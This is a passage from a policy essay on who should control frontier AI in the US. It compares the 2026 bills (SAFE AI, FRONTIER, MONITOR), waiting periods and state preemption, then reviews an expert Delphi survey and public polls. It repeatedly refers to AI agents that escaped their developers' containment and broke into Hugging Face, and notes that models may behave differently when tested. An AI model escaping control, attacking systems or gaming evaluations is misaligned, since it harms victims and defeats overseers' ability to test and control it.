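- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Government and industry control the pace of the most advanced development.

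The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

The evaluators are the strongest part of the plan, because they could have followed up the traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May. The waiting period is weaker because, as Gould and Bostock explained, developers continue their research during the wait with the best model already in use. Suppose a new model could finish its successor in a month and the previous model could do it in a month and a half. During a 75-day wait, the developer would finish the successor with the previous model before the wait ended. The rule would have delayed the successor by only two weeks. A waiting period is therefore least effective when AI research is moving fastest, which is when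 a speed limit matters most. A direct limit on how fast capabilities grow, or on how much computing power goes into research, would be harder to get round.

### The bills in Congress

Congress considered several proposals for such rules in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. In July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised without Obernolte's formal support. In early December, two Democrats and a Republican released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Democratic senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act.

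*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newer bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the June draft, and a dash marks a point on which the comparison gives no detail.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
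|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| **Who can block a model** | Not CAISI | The government | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval |
| **Licence needed for release?** | No | No | No, but models must meet government standards | Yes |
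| **Liability** | – | – | Developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties | – |
| **Limits on automated AI research** | None directly | None directly | CAISI can limit growth in capabilities and require human oversight | None directly |
| **State laws** | Overrides many rules for developers for three years | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
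| **Starting date** | – | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most rules after 18 months | – |

SAFE is best suited to loss of control. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the law would cover systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Under its liability rule, victims also wouldn't have to argue over who is responsible when no human directed the agents. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

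CAISI would probably need limits on both capabilities and computing power. A limit on capabilities depends on measuring them, which is difficult if models behave differently when tested. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it is a less reliable guide to danger because better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power.

It would also need many more people. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would come to 50, and CAISI has about 30 staff in total. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, warns that a required evaluation binds companies only as far as CAISI can carry it out. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. That favours SAFE over FRONTIER and MONITOR, provided Congress pays for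 the staff.

The 18-month wait is SAFE's biggest weakness. If Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its rules would start in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders in the meantime, but without most of the testing system that should inform them. The government would be in almost the same position as in June, when it shut down Fable 5 before it had worked out the facts.

MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, which can't release a model until it has approval. Aircraft are usually regulated this way, and it means the state doesn't have to prove danger in a hurry. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does in effect. But the table lists approval for release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. A licence meant to prevent loss of control would also have to cover training and internal use.

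FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. The advantage is that a regulator that doesn't yet know what good containment looks like couldn't write a bad method into law. The regulator could still suspend a model, but companies would be less able to predict what would lead to suspension.

### Which developers and which dangers

The bills also have to define whom they cover. The June draft applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would spare small firms, but it would also exempt an AI start-up that had raised billions and not yet sold anything. Such a start-up may have less to lose from an accident than an established company. The July version of FRONTIER instead defined a frontier model by its training computation, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman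 Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The July bill, the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The June draft didn't require a single incident, so it could have covered agents that did $10 million of damage in each of 200 separate attacks.

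### State laws

The bills' approach to preemption changed considerably over six months. The June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It would not have affected laws of general application or rules for models already in use, such as those on companion chatbots. But it could have overridden the main state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding these laws made it harmful on balance.

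The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation says it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September were still combining a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

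A single national rule makes more sense for containment than for most AI risks, since a laboratory can't contain the same agent in 50 different ways. But until a federal law takes effect, state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier developers. Removing them before then would leave a gap that could last 18 months under a timetable like SAFE's.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

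David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is familiar and has some basis. A large developer can pay for auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a small one. A delay that binds everyone also protects the leading company, which can wait without being overtaken.

The charge is less convincing for the other parts of the plan. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly restrict the few companies able to build them, and a government that can block training could block Anthropic's. The September coalition letter makes a similar demand for binding standards, and most of the groups that signed it don't sell AI models.

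Anthropic faced the opposite accusation a month earlier, over a confidential draft bill it had been showing lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

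In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests first and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had advocated since June. That month, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued for independent evaluation and for "surgical" preemption that left child safety and consumer protection to the states.

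Hashim's criticism is strong because of the word "imminent". A court might well decide that the hypothetical $500 billion disaster, with a 1% chance of happening each year, is not imminent. After the break-in at Hugging Face, officials who wanted to stop OpenAI's agents would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. The July FRONTIER bill used the same numbers but required a "material" risk, which is easier to establish.

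Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a clear threshold, because the government had just shut down the company's best models for 18 days without ever publishing its evidence. But published reasons, deadlines and a quick appeal can protect against arbitrary orders without requiring officials to wait until a disaster is close. The outline Amodei published in November is considerably tougher than the October draft, so outside criticism may have had some effect.

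Companies can thus skew rules in their favor by asking for expensive ones that rivals can't afford to follow or weak ones that limit what the government can do. Congress can use companies' technical advice without letting them set the threshold or choose the auditor.

### Three kinds of distrust

Sacks distrusts companies that ask for laws, yet he praised the same companies for "accepting responsibility" when they signed the Accord. These positions are compatible because a licence requirement can shut competitors out of the market, unlike a voluntary promise. But a promise also can't stop a competitor that never signed it or a signatory that changes its mind. Companies had already retreated from earlier promises to pause.

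The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is generally more suspicious of government power. From that point of view, an official who can halt a model can also punish a company for its politics. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical worry, and the same government would hold the new powers. The best reply is to limit those powers. Congress could require a published standard, apply it to every developer and give the regulator a head whom the president can't dismiss at will. These limits would help, but a determined administration could still pressure a company that needed its approval. This is a good reason to prefer SAFE's standards and targeted orders to licensing every release, unless the standards prove too weak.

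David Karpf distrusts executives, even sincere ones, and evaluators who are not backed by penalties. Amodei's November proposal for a law and a government power to block training partly meets his objection. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, shares Karpf's doubts about self-regulation and compares AI with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

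Most of the known facts about the summer's incidents support Karpf and Schiff. The companies knew their systems best and had already promised to be careful, but they still failed to contain their agents. The libertarian worry is more useful as advice on designing a regulator than as an argument against having one.

### Competition with China

Both sides also appeal to competition with China. Opponents of state control argue that American rules bind only companies within American reach, so if Chinese developers carry on, the dangerous system will still arrive at nearly the same time, but it will belong to a country whose government the United States trusts less. Amodei uses a version of this argument, though only against a full pause. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

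As with one company's delay, the strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead. If, for illustration, American developers are six months ahead and Chinese progress doesn't slow, a law that delays the Americans by three months still leaves them three months ahead. A nine-month delay puts them three months behind and gives the world only six more months, because Chinese developers get there by then. Competition with China is a better argument against a long delay than against a short one.

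Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably true up to a point, but a developer that is behind can keep copying existing models until it catches up. The effect on Chinese developers would be strongest once the American lead was nearly gone, so it doesn't make a long delay safe.

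Supporters of state control add that a company can't protect the lead alone. Only governments can restrict the export of advanced chips, and they have better means of stopping foreign spies from stealing a model. Amodei wants to keep strict export controls while pacing American development. These aims are consistent because a larger lead allows a longer delay. Deciding how much of the lead to give up for safety is also a judgement about national security, and a developer with a new model to sell is badly placed to make it.

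A slowdown that included China would require an agreement between governments. Companies can't sign a treaty or inspect a foreign laboratory, and American competitors could break antitrust law by agreeing to delay their products. In their statement, the employees ask for an international effort for much the same reason. The White House has taken a small step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline commits neither country to slow down, but it might help each learn sooner that the other had lost control of a system.

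## What experts and the public say about who is responsible

Disputes over who should control AI depend partly on whom people trust and how much risk they will accept. Researchers have surveyed both AI specialists and the American public. One survey of specialists, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, though some people may still move towards the majority view.

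### How the Delphi study worked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers recruited participants by emailing people from a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, using professional networks, and opening a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk.

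The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

Each expert rated the severity of harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments added no new precautions, then assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

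Experts also rated how responsible seven groups are for each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The groups included developers of general-purpose AI, businesses that deploy AI, users, and "governance actors", which make or enforce laws, standards or guidelines.

### Whom the experts held responsible

Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. They agreed on this most often for failures of AI systems and for malicious use, such as hacking. Governance actors also scored 4 or 5 for most risks. Users scored 3 at most, and members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable.

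These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
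| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Comparing the two sets of ratings doesn't help much in dividing risks between companies and the state, because developers and governance actors both score highly for almost every risk, whether or not it is among the most severe. Governance actors also include standards bodies, many of which are private, so a high score for this group indicates support for outside rules, but not necessarily for state rules.

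It is just as hard to tell how much precautions would help without a law. Experts thought that affordable measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half, but the scenario they considered combined the efforts of companies and governments.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a division of labour. A developer can reduce several severe risks at once by improving one model, since people could use the same model for hacking, disinformation and weapons. Unemployment and concentration of power need labour protections and competition policy, which a developer's safety team can't provide. Their argument is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the scores.

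The categories are also broad. False information includes everything from a shop's chatbot misquoting its refund policy to falsehoods that worsen a pandemic, so its place in the top five doesn't justify government inspection of shops' chatbots.

Some of the most useful comments came from experts who disagreed with the majority about a particular risk. One thought the business deploying an AI system was primarily responsible for privacy, because it decides what data to collect, which supplier to use and how long to keep records. Another objected to treating people who see toxic content as innocent victims, since users often prompt the AI to produce it. These experts assigned responsibility to whoever controls the relevant decision, so the responsible party differs by risk.

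### Causing harm, preventing it and having a duty

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Saeri and colleagues defined it as a combination of causing or contributing to a harm, having the skills and resources to address it, and having an obligation to take the lead. Experts had to cover all three with one score.

One example of the difficulty is governance failure, one of the 24 risks, which the study defines as regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. Legislators have a duty to pass adequate rules, but companies have much of the knowledge needed to write them. A company that lobbies against a good rule also helps cause the failure. Two experts could agree on all of this and still give legislators different scores because one was thinking about duty and the other about knowledge.

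The experts' comments on governance actors show the same problem. One expert, writing about AI fraud, rated them "minimally responsible" and compared them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes that come before them. This expert was thinking mainly about who causes the harm. Another wrote that it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public", which is a claim about duty. A third raised governance actors' score for AI that works worse for some groups than others, arguing that only they can set binding standards and that companies can deploy such systems because the rules are missing. On that view, governance actors can prevent the harm and also contribute to it by doing nothing.

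The comparison with judges fits courts better than it fits inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration didn't design the 737 MAX, but its job was to keep unsafe aircraft from flying, so it shares responsibility for the crashes.

Another expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that users should bear more of the responsibility for discrimination because manufacturers who had to answer for stabbings would make only blunt knives. The comparison is a fair warning against making models useless, but it fits hiring software badly. An employer may not know that its software marks down older applicants, whereas someone who stabs a person knows what they are doing.

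These disagreements are largely about values, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so more data won't settle them. Asking experts to score cause, ability and duty separately would at least show where they disagree.

### Who was on the panel

Among participants who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only 12 people worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, so the panel included few people from the two groups it held most responsible. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

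People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing risks than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

The study isn't fully independent of other research on AI governance. Many of the panellists are among its 188 authors, and two of those authors, Cristian Trout and Marta Ziosi, have done work on insurance and risk management that also supports a role for government. The panel finished before the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have made experts more worried about developers, and before the Fable 5 shutdown, which might have made them more worried about governments.

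### What Americans want

Pollsters have asked more directly about companies and the state. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) covers a June poll by an organisation that favours stronger AI rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

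| Poll | Who answered | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | Who should write the rules? (several answers allowed) | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | Who should test AI before release? (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
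| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

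The AP-NORC poll has the stronger sample of the two 2026 polls because NORC recruits its panel by random selection. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for every difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

Few people in any of these polls wanted companies to act alone. In Gallup's survey, however, respondents were as likely to favor shared rules written by companies as shared rules written by government. They also treated writing rules and testing as separate jobs, and preferred independent experts to officials for testing. Supporters of licensed private auditors propose a similar division.

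In Gallup's survey, 80% of Americans also wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. But Gallup didn't say how much slower, or what people might have to give up, and someone who would accept a six-week delay to a chatbot might not accept a two-year delay to a new medicine.

Most of these polls were about advanced AI or AI in general, so they provide little evidence of people's views on hiring software. A University of Maryland survey is more relevant because it covered AI that makes decisions. Respondents saw arguments on both sides before answering. A majority found the argument that compulsory disclosure would be government overreach convincing, but 74% still wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained such systems. Support was nearly the same among Republicans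 (77%) and Democrats (76%).

### How wording and party change the answer

Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could cite the first result to claim that most voters want a ban, although most of the same voters chose safety standards when given that option.

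Support for a government agency also depends on how the question is asked. In October, MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The same month, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 33% chose a new federal agency when asked to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, and AI companies got 21%. Both results can be true because a person can support an agency without ranking it among the three bodies they trust most. The word "bipartisan" probably also increased support in the Harris poll.

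Poll results on foreign competition vary in a similar way. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half called competing with China a very or extremely important aim for government AI policy (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 80% said the same about keeping AI under human control.

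Party differences are often small, and which party is more supportive varies by subject. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported government-led standards, while 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported federal testing for national security risks. The AI Policy Institute (2026) told respondents that these tests would check whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Republicans may have been more supportive of testing because the question emphasized security or because a Republican administration would run the tests.

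Some evidence supports the second explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. If people judge a regulator by the president in office, public support for it could change after every election. An agency with some independence from the White House might keep that support longer. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

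### Public consent and the state's competence

How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, so public opinion is good evidence on it. If voters prefer required review to voluntary review by three to one, a company can't easily claim public consent for regulating itself. People may also support a power with obvious dangers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80% would let the federal government block a risky AI system. The survey appeared less than two weeks after officials let Fable 5 back on the market.

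But few respondents could know whether officials would use that power well. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit companies, and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. This shows that respondents distrust companies, but it doesn't show that a government agency would write better rules. Most respondents probably weren't thinking of a particular bill, such as the draft Great American AI Act.

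"Independent experts" were popular in the polls, but the poll questions didn't specify who would choose and pay them, which is the hardest question to settle. Arthur Andersen was formally independent of Enron but had a lot to lose by auditing it strictly, and many people who want independent testing would presumably reject an auditor in that position.

Specialists can say more about which measures are likely to work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on safety measures. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62–87% said the same of outside audits before release. These are opinions, and they don't show whether a public or a private auditor would find more faults. Giving both auditors the same model with a hidden dangerous ability would test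 that more directly.
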